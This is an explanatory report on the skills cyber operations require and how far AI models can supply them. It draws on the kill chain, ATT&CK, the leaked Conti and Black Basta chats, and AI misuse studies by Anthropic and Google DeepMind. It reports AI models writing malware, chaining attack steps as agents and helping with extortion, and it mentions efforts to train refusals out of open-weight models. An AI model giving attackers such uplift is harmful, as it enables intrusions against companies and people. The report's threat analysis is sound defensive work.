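# The skills a cyber operation needs, and which of them AI models can supply

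## The stages of a cyber operation and the skills each one needs

A cyber operation is a planned attempt to enter someone else's computer systems and act there against the owner's wishes. Intelligence services run these operations to read the files of governments and companies, armed forces to disrupt equipment, and criminals to steal or extort money. The steps of an operation require quite different skills. Someone who can fake a convincing letter from a supplier may not know how to find a flaw in a mail server. Few people have all the skills, so attackers have worked in teams, bought what they lacked, or stayed with easy targets.

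Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, offer another way around the problem. They can explain technical subjects, write code and, with suitable software around them, operate other programs. Whether this makes a weak attacker dangerous depends on which skills the operation needs and which of those the model can supply. A skill gap is a skill that the operation needs and the attacker lacks.

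### An invented intrusion

Marlow Pumps is an imaginary manufacturer with 400 employees, a Windows network and two people in its IT department. Three criminals want to copy its files and demand money for keeping them private.

The group starts by researching the target. Marlow's website lists its managers, its job advertisements mention the software it uses, and a trade magazine has reported a large new contract. The group has to use this information to work out who handles invoices, which systems face the internet and whether the company could pay enough to justify the effort. This research takes patience and some understanding of how companies work, but little technical skill.

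Next they need initial access, the first entry into the target's systems. They could write to an accounts clerk, posing as a supplier that Marlow uses. This is spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for a particular person or organisation. The skill needed is deception, which includes answering sensibly if the clerk replies with a question.

They could also go through the software. Marlow's employees connect from home through a device with a serious flaw, and the IT department has yet to install the repair its maker published. An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to make software do what it should not. The skill needed to find and exploit flaws varies enormously. Running somebody else's exploit against an unrepaired device may take very little, while discovering a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can take an expert months. Smeets (2022),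 in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, warns against exaggerating the importance of zero-days even for states. He cites Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at the US National Security Agency, who said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Old flaws stay useful because repairs come slowly. Makers of industrial control software take 150 days on average to produce one.

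If the clerk opens the attachment, the group next wants a program on her computer that keeps working after a restart and accepts commands from outside. Writing such a program, or altering an existing one to run on Marlow's machines, requires programming skill.

The planted program has to reach a server that the group controls, and the group has to learn which machines Marlow owns and how they communicate. Both tasks require knowledge of networks and protocols. A network protocol is a set of rules for how machines exchange messages, including which machine sends first, how each message is formatted, and what counts as a reply. Web browsers, printers and file servers all follow published protocols. Some industrial equipment follows rules that few people outside the manufacturer know, and an outsider who wants to control it must reconstruct the rules from recorded traffic.

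Post-exploitation is everything an attacker does inside a network after first getting in, and at Marlow most of it is Windows administration. The clerk's computer holds little of value. The designs and contracts are on servers she has no permission to open. Those permissions are controlled by Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users, computers and permissions. When an employee logs in, Active Directory checks who she is (authentication) and what she may do (authorisation). CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes it as the most widely used product for authentication and authorisation in company networks worldwide, and as a routine target. Anyone who gains administrator rights over it can open almost anything. NCSC NZ's *Joint Guidance*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity centre and its foreign partners, attributes its weakness partly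 to permissive default settings and complex relationships among its users and machines. The group has to understand those relationships to get from the clerk's account to one with the access it needs. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement.

Meanwhile, Marlow's defences are running, including endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on computers and servers that records activity, flags suspicious behaviour and can block it. Older antivirus programs mainly recognise known malicious files, while EDR also monitors what programs and users do. But much of what intruders do looks like ordinary work. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues point out in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018) that an alert for every routine network check or login would swamp the analysts, and that only context shows whether the use of an account is malicious. Avoiding detection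 therefore depends heavily on knowing what is normal at Marlow. A related skill is operational security, which means leaving few traces and hiding who is responsible.

The group reaches the file servers and finds several million documents. Handling stolen data means picking out the few thousand that would embarrass Marlow or help its competitors, and getting them out of the network. Someone has to read the documents, possibly in a foreign language, and judge their value.

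In the last stage, the group must set a price, persuade frightened managers that it will keep its word, and collect the money without revealing its identity. A spy service's last stage is instead to turn stolen files into intelligence, which requires someone who knows the subject to interpret them. Smeets includes linguists and analysts who know the target country or organisation among the people a state cyber force needs.

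### Why the standard models list actions

Defenders had described intrusions in stages long before language models mattered. The best-known scheme comes from three employees of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, called it the intrusion kill chain and gave it seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
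2. Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit with a remote access program in one package, often a document.
3. Delivery: the package travels to the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: a software flaw, or a person who opens the file, sets the attacker's code running.
5. Installation: the code establishes itself so that access lasts.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker gains direct control.
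7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for, typically copying data out.

The name "kill chain" comes from American military targeting doctrine, in which a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that defenders can stop an attack by blocking any one stage. They describe three attempts by one attacker over seven months. In the first, the defenders blocked the delivery and discovered a zero-day. The attacker later repackaged the same exploit and delivered it by a new route, which got past the earlier defences, but a countermeasure at another stage stopped the attempt. An attacker who is highly skilled at one stage can therefore still fail if the defender recognises the rest of the operation.

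The same logic applies to skills, though less strictly. An attacker who can't manage one stage fails unless there is a way around it, and there often is. For example, somebody who logs in with a stolen password needs no exploit and no package to deliver. Attackers also try again when they fail. The chain's focus on the break-in is a bigger limitation for studying skills. Six of its seven stages lead up to the attacker's control of a first machine, so nearly everything the group did inside Marlow's network falls into the seventh.

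ATT&CK is much more detailed. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, built it for exercises on its own corporate network in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. The teams needed a common list of attackers' behaviour. In ATT&CK, a tactic is a short-term goal, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a means of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. The ATT&CK matrix has a column of techniques for each tactic. According to Strom and colleagues, the first public version, released in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version, ATT&CK 20, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Slightly older publications count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split "Defense Evasion"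 into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" until April 2026.

Both schemes list actions because defenders wrote them for defenders. A company can record a login, a new program or a large outgoing transfer and match each with a countermeasure. Strom and colleagues chose ATT&CK's level of detail for this purpose. Logs don't show how well the intruder understood what they were doing, because an expert, a beginner following instructions and software acting alone can all leave the same entry. However, MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2023) for CAPEC, a collection of attack patterns, provides one field for the skills or knowledge an attack requires and another for the resources.

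The skills from the Marlow case can be set beside the two schemes, though the fit is loose.

| Skill | Kill chain stage | Main ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Deception | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Weaponization, exploitation | Initial Access, Privilege Escalation |
| Programming | Weaponization, installation | Resource Development, Execution, Persistence |
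| Networks and protocols | Command and control, actions on objectives | Command and Control, Discovery |
| Windows administration | Actions on objectives | Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| Avoiding detection | All | Stealth, Defense Impairment |
| Handling stolen data | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration |
| Getting paid | None of its own | None of its own; Impact covers the damage that puts pressure on a victim |

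Counting the techniques an attacker uses AI for is a poor way to judge the risk they pose. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They mapped each account's use of Claude to ATT&CK techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The median account covered 16 techniques, a breadth that five years earlier might have pointed to a well-resourced group. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27), as did the user's technical skill (r = 0.28). The one operation that scored 100 used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had set up the AI to link the steps by itself, which the version of ATT&CK in use at the time had no entry for.

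These figures need some care because Anthropic devised the score and the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify. The score adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, so it measures how worrying a case looks and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The finding about technique counts is still hard to dismiss, since the same ordinary techniques appear at both ends of the scale. MITRE has begun to adapt by adding AI-enabled techniques in version 20, which also records an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

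### Knowledge, skill, judgement and resources

"Skill" covers several things, and a model may supply some of them better than others. NIST's *NICE Framework Glossary of Terms*, a US government vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs, defines knowledge as concepts that a person can retrieve from memory, and skill as the capacity to perform an observable action. One of Marlow's intruders may know what Active Directory does but lack the hands-on skill to work with a real one, with its odd names, forgotten accounts and error messages.

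A cyber operation also needs judgement, which has no separate entry in the NIST glossary. Judgement means choosing well when information is incomplete, such as when deciding whether an unguarded server is a lucky find or a trap, whether to continue tonight or wait, and how much money to demand. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is harder to know what an attack tool will meet inside a target, and how to cope with it, than to find an exploitable flaw. If Geer is right, someone using a model that excels at finding flaws could still get stuck when trying to exploit them.

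Besides skills, an operation needs resources such as money, servers, stolen credentials and trusted partners. According to Smeets, the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for its operations against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. He also describes the Dutch mole who posed as a mechanic and helped the United States and Israel get the Stuxnet virus into an Iranian nuclear plant. Technical advice cannot replace a person inside the building. But resources can replace skills. For example, a group with money can buy a working password instead of tricking someone into revealing one.

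In *STIX™ Version 2.0. Part 1*, a standard format for sharing information about threats, OASIS deliberately separates attackers' skill from their resources, because a skilled attacker may have very few resources and an unskilled one may have the backing of a crime ring. Its scale of attacker sophistication has seven levels. At "none", people run tools they don't understand. An "intermediate" attacker has the abilities of an IT professional and handles ready-made toolkits well. An "advanced" one writes tools for flaws that others have found, and an "expert" can also attack unknown flaws. The top two levels don't fully separate skill from resources, since OASIS describes "innovators" as well-funded teams and reserves "strategic" for states that can tamper with a product before it reaches the customer. Skill and resources are also hard to separate in practice at the top of the scale.

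### Three ways a model can supply a skill

A model can advise a person. One of Marlow's intruders sees an unfamiliar error and describes it to a chatbot, which explains the error and suggests what to do. The intruder still has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the suggestion on a live system.

A model can also build a tool that the person runs. The person may need little programming skill to use it, but may not be able to fix it if it breaks on a machine it wasn't written for.

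The model can also do the work itself as an agent, which is a language model set up to use tools and act over many steps. The agent inspects a machine, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. The person's only role may be to name the target.

Attackers already use models in all these ways, though some more than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists requests from real misuse at every stage of the kill chain. People asked models to research published flaws, add encryption to existing malware, make fraudulent business emails more persuasive and help find sensitive documents in large collections. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools and other capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5 percent used it for lateral movement, but those accounts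 had higher risk scores.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do, or how fast they can do it, when they have an AI model. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster or on a larger scale. For example, a fluent email writer who uses a model to produce five hundred emails a day instead of ten has gained throughput but no new skill.

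Uplift is the improvement over what people can do without the model, so it depends on the starting point. If beginners complete a task 10 percent of the time with a search engine and 35 percent of the time when they also have a model, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If the comparison group had no search engine, the measured uplift would also include what beginners could have learned from websites. A person who gets a large uplift can still be fairly weak. *Near-term impact of AI on cyber threat* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicted that the least skilled attackers would gain the most in deception and password theft, though from a low base.

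Chatbots and agents need separate judgements because they depend on the user's ability in different ways. A chatbot may be able to give the right answer, but the user may fail to ask for it or may misapply it, so testing the model alone reveals little about uplift. The natural way to measure uplift is to give the same task to people with and without the model. With an agent, the user's ignorance matters less and the agent's own reliability matters more. An agent that gets each of twenty dependent steps right 95 percent of the time completes all twenty in about 36 percent of attempts, unless it detects its mistakes and recovers, as a good agent often does. Researchers test whether agents can complete such long sequences in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defence. A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which the solver proves success by recovering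 a hidden string, usually tests a shorter piece of work.

An agent can also give people an ability without giving them the skill. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* compares these people to the "script kiddies" of earlier decades, who ran other people's hacking tools with little idea of how they worked. According to the essay, most of today's AI systems can carry out attacks with minimal prompting, although all of them do better when a skilled person uses them.

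The product's name doesn't reliably show which of these is happening. Four fifths of the users in the Anthropic study used Claude Code, a programming tool that can act as an agent, and their risk scores looked no different from those of people who only chatted. Many of the Claude Code users had only asked it to write code. Separating what the model did from what the person did requires checking the record of each case.

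The skills an attacker can get from a model also depend on access. Developers use safeguards such as training, filters and account checks to try to stop their models from helping with attacks. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now block requests for ransomware as they arrive. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer has no account to ban, and users can try to train the refusals away. If safeguards prevent an attacker from using a model's skill, the attacker still lacks that skill, at least until an open-weight model can supply it.

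## Who does what in a ransomware gang: the leaked Conti chats

Conti was a real gang that extorted companies and hospitals from 2020 to 2022. It used ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. It also copied files and threatened to publish them. Conti had dozens of people on its payroll, and most of them did one small part of the work, whereas the three people who attacked the imaginary Marlow Pumps had to cover every skill between them.

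Outsiders know how the gang divided its work because someone published its internal chats. On 25 February 2022, a day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Conti announced its support for the Russian government. Two days later, an account called ContiLeaks started releasing the gang's messages. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, count 168,740 messages sent under 450 user names between June 2020 and March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the gang worked without capable language models.

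About ten weeks of the chats are missing, members encrypted some conversations, and one person could use several names. The chats are very probably genuine, though. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) point out in *Money Over Morals* that the gaps match periods when law enforcement disrupted the gang, and that Bitcoin addresses in the chats are consistent with those already known from Conti's ransoms.

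### The posts and the payroll

Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) sorts the active members by occupation. Coders wrote the ransomware, the programs that kept control of infected machines, and the servers and web pages behind them. Reverse engineers took other people's programs apart to learn how they worked. In mid-2020, for instance, they studied another gang's ransomware while the coders built Conti's. Crypters rewrote the finished malware so that security products would not recognise it but it would still do the same thing. Testers then ran the result against those products. System administrators set up servers, registered domain names and managed accounts, much as in any IT department.

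The intruders took over once the gang had initial access. Colleagues called them "pentesters", the usual word for people hired to test a company's security. They handled post-exploitation, which here meant gaining administrator rights over the whole network so that the gang could copy and encrypt the data. The gang's researchers looked up the victim's industry and revenue to find a high demand that the victim could still pay, and negotiators bargained with the victim through a chat page. AI models have since done such work in some extortion cases.

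Recruiters and managers kept the group running. Patrick reports in *Conti leaks* that Chad Whelan and three other Australian criminologists were able to identify the functions of 104 people. They counted six who recruited and processed new staff and only two negotiators. The number of negotiators is probably too low, since one manager mentioned two whole offices of people who spoke to victims.

A manager known as Mango sent Stern, the gang's leader, a list of the teams he paid. The averages are calculated from his figures, which Gray and colleagues reproduce.

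| Team | People | Monthly budget | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team (one yet to start) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Mango's list leaves out part of the gang, and the gang's size changed quickly. According to Krebs on Security (2022), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, Mango reported 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. Krebs puts most salaries at $1,000 to $2,000 a month, which fits the table. Patrick gives $10,000 to $20,000 as typical for new employees, which can hardly be right for the people on Mango's list. Some did earn much more than the average. Mango wrote that good coders made $5,000 to $10,000. According to Check Point Research, negotiators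 and the researchers who helped them received 0.5 to 1 percent of each ransom, so a $2 million payment brought at least $10,000, or five months' wages for most of their colleagues.

Taking software apart without its source code is a demanding skill, yet the reverse engineers in the table earned less on average than the people who searched public sources for information about companies. Local wages and the mix of seniority may explain some of this, but the gang evidently did not pay people according to the technical difficulty of their work.

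Conti's members could be specialists and still discuss many topics. Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023), in *Conti Inc*, used machine learning to sort the discussions and found five topics: business, technical matters, management, malware, and customer service or problem solving. Only 4 percent of members kept to specialised discussions, and Ruellan and colleagues call the other 96 percent all-rounders. But the method measures what people talked about. A tester who reports a fault, asks for his wages and complains about a server has touched several topics without being able to write ransomware or break into a network.

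*Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) compares Conti with LockBit and BlackCat, two other large gangs, and finds that both also separated the developers of the ransomware from the people who carried out attacks. Much less is known about the internal structure of these two gangs, because neither suffered a leak on Conti's scale.

### Routine work and scarce people

Much of the work was dull. Bentley, who ran the testing, told a new colleague that it was "generally not difficult, but monotonous". Microsoft updated Windows' built-in antivirus program about every four hours, and the testers had to recheck the gang's malware after each update. Krebs on Security describes people who worked for days without a break, managers who ignored requests for time off, and high turnover among junior staff.

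The administrators spent much of their time asking for money to pay bills. Several times a week someone reported overdue invoices for servers, domain names or other services. In September 2020 an employee called Carter admitted he had forgotten to renew a domain name and had probably lost the gang's infected machines as a result. Krebs found that Conti repeatedly lost control of machines it could have used to launch attacks because of oversights like this.

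Criminologists had already noticed how much of cybercrime consists of such chores. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues draw on years of posts from criminal forums and chat channels to argue that the underground economy has become industrialised, with shared infrastructure that somebody has to maintain. Their 2020 summary for the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper describes the daily work of running a service as keeping customers satisfied, avoiding the police, coping with bans from hosting companies and enforcing the service's own rules. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a sequel on the same blog, adds that the customers of these services need almost no skill, because they can rent what earlier criminals had to build.

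The Conti chats suggest that Collier and colleagues' argument largely holds for a gang that breaks into companies itself, although they studied people who run services for other criminals. Gray and colleagues conclude that the gang's operations centred on the mundane work of running infrastructure, and that its most important members were the managers who oversaw and paid for that work.

It is harder to establish how replaceable the junior staff were. Cornell and colleagues divided the chats into four periods and measured how quickly new names appeared in each. The most active quarter of the names appeared almost immediately in every period, while less active names kept appearing until the end. People who write less take longer to show up even if they were there all along, so the researchers also shuffled the conversations into random order. New names stopped appearing much sooner in the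 shuffled chats than in the real ones, which means that less active people really were coming and going. A new name may belong to an old member, so this doesn't measure hiring, but it agrees with what Krebs read in the messages.

Even dull jobs could be hard to fill. Conti's recruiters complained that they were swamped with unsuitable candidates. They bought software that gave them unauthorised access to the CVs on a Russian job site, and they copied the contact details of people who had answered a rival gang's job advertisement. Stern offered a bonus to anyone who brought in a coder who stayed more than a month. The gang was also short of experienced managers. In September 2020 someone asked 64 members at once whether they had experience of project management or of working in a programming team.

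The gang widened its pool of recruits by hiring people who did not know what they were working on. A programmer known as Zulas probably wrote the server side of Trickbot, malware that the gang used to infect machines, but he believed he was working on a system for analysing advertisements. Stern said in the chats that a coder might write one module without understanding the whole, and that those who eventually found out got a pay rise and mostly stayed.

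The people who broke into networks or deceived victims needed to be skilled already. Gray and colleagues report that late in 2021, a user called JordanConti advertised on a criminal forum for top network specialists who could deal with EDR and backups, and for owners of networks of infected company computers, especially in the United States. He also wanted spammers "who could beautifully send letters" to individual recipients, again mainly Americans, which meant spear phishing in a foreign language. The advertisement shows only that these jobs were open, but they required proven ability, whereas a tester could learn the routine on the job. Managers also expected the intruders to be available at New Year, when most other staff were on holiday, because an absence could give a victim time to discover the break-in.

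### Bought skills and trusted people

Conti got some of the skills it used from outsiders. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to other criminals. According to the Center for Internet Security's *The Conti Leaks*, a gang that buys access saves the time it would have spent breaking in and can attack more victims. Conti also seems to have contracted out much of its spam. Its testers needed security products to test against, but the makers were unwilling to sell to criminals. In at least one case, a third party bought the product for the gang at a hefty mark-up.

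Selling was also part of Conti's business. In ransomware as a service, a core group supplies the malware, and independent attackers, called affiliates, use it and share the proceeds. Phipps and Nurse write that Conti was an exception and paid its affiliates a fixed wage, but Bitcoin records suggest that at least some affiliates received a share of the ransom. Gray and colleagues examined 32 confirmed Conti payment addresses. From 17 of them, the ransom went immediately to two wallets in an exact proportion, most often 20 percent to the gang and the rest apparently to the affiliate.

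The market for such services has outlasted Conti. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* counts 93 new ransomware variants in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, and finds that gangs increasingly depend on outside suppliers such as access brokers. So even before language models were useful, anyone with enough money could buy several of the skills they lacked. A study that credits a model with giving beginners initial access should compare that help with the price of buying the access.

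Criminals who buy services also need to trust the seller, who could simply keep the money. Conti interviewed candidates and sometimes required another criminal to vouch for them. Laundering depends on trust even more, because the criminal has to hand over the proceeds. Flare's *From Dirty Crypto to Clean Money* found at least 44 laundering services on the main Russian-language forums. These services typically leave a deposit of around $100,000 with a third party to reassure customers. The hardest part is later turning the cryptocurrency into income that looks legitimate, and criminals who manage it tend to keep their methods secret.

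Conti's members were not good at laundering money. Gray and colleagues traced $4.3 million from wallets in the chats to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, two exchanges that check their customers' identities. CISO2CISO reports similar findings by the criminologist Mirko Nazzari, who concluded that members' lack of expertise extended to laundering. Only about a quarter of the wallets that received more than $1,000 used a mixer, a service that blends many people's coins to obscure where they came from.

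A chatbot could have warned them about exchanges that check identities. It would be less useful for the later stages of laundering. Detailed guidance on those is rare even on criminal forums, so a model has presumably had little to learn from. It also can't vouch for a stranger or make a launderer return the money.

The gang's members also lacked trust in one another. In August 2021 an affiliate published Conti's training materials, and according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime he said he did it because of poor pay. The much larger leak came six months later, when Stern had been silent for weeks and wages were arriving late.

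### Black Basta and its ChatGPT accounts

A second leak, from the ransomware gang Black Basta, covers a period when criminals did have language models. The gang had links to Conti. Its leaked messages date from September 2023 to September 2024, according to *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal the gang's operations* (Paganini, 2025). By CyberScoop's count, Black Basta attacked 520 victims and collected at least $107 million before it shut down in 2025.

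Abnormal AI, which sells email security, reports that in April 2024 the gang's leader obtained stolen logins for paid ChatGPT accounts and shared them with the other members. They used the accounts for various kinds of work, and using stolen accounts helped hide their identities. Abnormal AI considers this proof that the gang had moved beyond experiments and made AI part of its operations. That may be true, but the shared logins don't show how much ChatGPT improved the members' abilities.

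The division of labour had changed little. A team that deceived people by telephone worked from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m. Moscow time, which covers much of the American working day. Outside contractors supplied malware services, more callers and spam. The gang kept paying people to deceive even though a stolen password could give it access to an AI model that wrote fluent English. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so this is weak evidence of what a gang would do now.

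Black Basta broke up over problems that better software would not have fixed. Members argued about pay, and some feared the consequences of an attack on a Russian bank. According to researchers cited by Paganini, some members also cheated victims by taking ransoms without supplying a working decryption key, and important members left for other groups.

### What a state needs, and what a model could replace

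Governments have a similar problem assembling skills. More than 40 have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. Smeets divides what such a force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. He puts people first because, according to American University's review of *No Shortcuts*, the book in which he develops the scheme, operations depend on talented people, who need exploits and tools to do their work.

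Exploits and tools are the elements a model comes closest to replacing, since both are mostly code. But a tool also has to work against the target's current defences. Conti had a staff of testers to check this and needed a middleman to get the security products they tested against. An agent could take over the repetitive checking, which follows a fixed procedure and has a clear result, but somebody would still have to obtain the products.

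Whether an AI agent could prevent an infrastructure failure depends on the cause. An agent that tracked renewal dates would have prevented Carter's forgotten payment. On other occasions Carter knew which bills were due but had no Bitcoin to pay them, so better administrative skill would not have helped.

Staff are harder to judge as a whole because their jobs differed so much. Models can now do much of the work that Conti's coders, testers and administrators did. Replacing them would have saved Conti fairly little relative to its income. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million in salaries and $77.9 million in income, and the true income was certainly higher, since the analysis company Chainalysis estimated $180 million for 2021 alone. The greater benefit would have been secrecy, because fewer employees could have leaked the chats. A group as small as Marlow's attackers could gain even more.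 They never had $146,000 a month to spend on staff, so a model would do work that they could not afford to hire people for.

Organisational structure is the element a model is least able to supply. A model could have done some of Mango's paperwork, and Krebs thought the gang badly needed software to track its tasks. But Stern's position depended on his control of the money and his staff's belief that he would pay them. A state also needs someone with authority over both military operations and espionage, to keep them from interfering with each other. Attackers who replaced most of their staff with AI agents would need less organisation, though they would still have to agree on targets and on who holds the money.

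## Which skills hold attackers back: Google DeepMind's 2025 bottleneck study

Conti dealt with missing skills by hiring people or buying services, so each skill had a price. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to estimate such prices for whole attacks and find out which ones an AI model could lower. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an operation that cost the attacker most or fail most often. Help with those stages is worth much more to an attacker than help with a stage that was already easy.

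The researchers wanted results that defenders could use. Developers usually test a model's hacking ability with separate puzzles, but a high score in reverse engineering doesn't show a company which defences to pay for. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) also point out in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that frameworks such as ATT&CK were not designed for attackers who use AI.

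### From 12,000 attempts to 50 challenges

The study began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The attempts came from over 20 countries and included known hacking groups' use of Gemini, Google's own model. These records show what attackers wanted from AI, not what they got from it. Rodriguez and colleagues combined them with a public list of major incidents and with investigations by Mandiant, a Google company that helps organisations recover from break-ins. From these sources, they chose seven typical attack chains.

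| Attack chain | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Deceives someone into opening a file, following a link or giving up a password | Leak of Democratic National Committee emails, 2016 |
| Malware | Gets a harmful program onto the victim's machines | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Floods a service with traffic until it stops responding | Attack on the internet company Dyn, 2016 |
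| Man in the middle | Intercepts traffic between two parties and may change it | GuptiMiner, 2024 |
| SQL injection | Enters database commands into a website's input fields | Theft of TalkTalk customers' data, 2015 |
| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw unknown to those who could fix it | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code in a web page that runs in visitors' browsers | Attacks on Roundcube webmail, 2024 |

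The categories overlap, since Stuxnet was malware too and phishing often delivers malware. The researchers favoured attacks that were common and damaging, and ones where AI seemed likely to help. That suits a study of where to strengthen defences, but it means the seven chains can't show what share of all attacks AI would change.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their selection of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians price every month to measure inflation. They want to reassess the same attacks whenever models improve.

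To find which stages demand the most from attackers, Google DeepMind first reviewed Mandiant's reconstructions of past attacks, which give timelines and describe each phase. For phishing, the likely bottlenecks were gathering information about the target, making the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it. For a zero-day attack, they included finding the flaw, writing an exploit that works reliably on different systems, and using it before anyone publishes a fix. Google DeepMind then surveyed experts to quantify the demands of the phases in particular attacks.

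To test the skills behind the stages that hold attackers back, the researchers then used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The challenges were unpublished, so a model could not have learned the solutions during training. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single machine or service, others to act without alerting security software, and others to work through a small simulated network.

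The plan's last step was to turn the test results into a score for how much a model reduces the cost of attacks. The published results include success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings, but no such score and no measurements of hours or dollars saved.

### What each stage costs an expert

For the survey, Rodriguez and colleagues selected thirteen attacks since 2010 that caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm. The attacks included Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the 2017 data theft from Equifax, and Conti's 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Ten of Google's offensive security experts each assessed two of the attacks. They estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending, such as on hardware, a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. They gave ranges, rated their own confidence and commented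 on one another's estimates.

The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost.

| Kill chain stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
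| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponization, the preparation of the exploit and the malware, has a high average cost, equal to about five months of an expert's pay. The average for actions on objectives is even higher, but almost all of it comes from SolarWinds, the espionage operation discovered in 2020 in which intruders reached their victims through a tampered software update. Without SolarWinds, that average falls to $16,500, or 11 percent of the total.

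The 10 percent threshold is low. If an attack's cost were spread evenly over seven stages, each would account for about 14 percent and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The cost shares are therefore more informative than the bottleneck counts, though they still depend on one or two people's estimates for each attack.

The survey is also limited because it measures how much effort a stage takes an expert, not whether a beginner can complete it. Actions on objectives, for example, includes lateral movement through a Windows network. An expert who knows Active Directory may get through this in a few days, but the group attacking Marlow Pumps might never manage it. Conversely, a stage that takes experts a lot of effort may matter little to a beginner who can buy the result.

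### The argument that costs could collapse

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from advanced AI is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on experts. The difficulty of finding unknown flaws, writing exploits and carrying out elaborate deceptions has largely limited complex attacks to people with money and staff. If a model does much of that work, attacks cost less and more people can afford them. The computer scientist Nadya Bliss similarly says in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a fairly sophisticated attacker.

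The survey's figures suggest a limit to how far the total cost of an attack could fall. If a model eliminated the cost of weaponization, an average attack would still cost 64 percent as much as before. If it also eliminated the cost of reconnaissance, 45 percent would remain. To cut the total drastically, a model would have to help with most of the stages, and the ones it handled badly would then make up most of the remaining cost.

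The argument is stronger for attackers who lack an expert altogether. If a small group can't afford five months of an expert's salary to develop an exploit, and that is the only stage out of its reach, a model that supplies it makes the attack possible, even though the saving is only a third of the total. A rich intelligence service would mostly save time. So the same model could give the group capability uplift and the service only throughput uplift, and an average cost reduction would not show the difference.

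### Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successors

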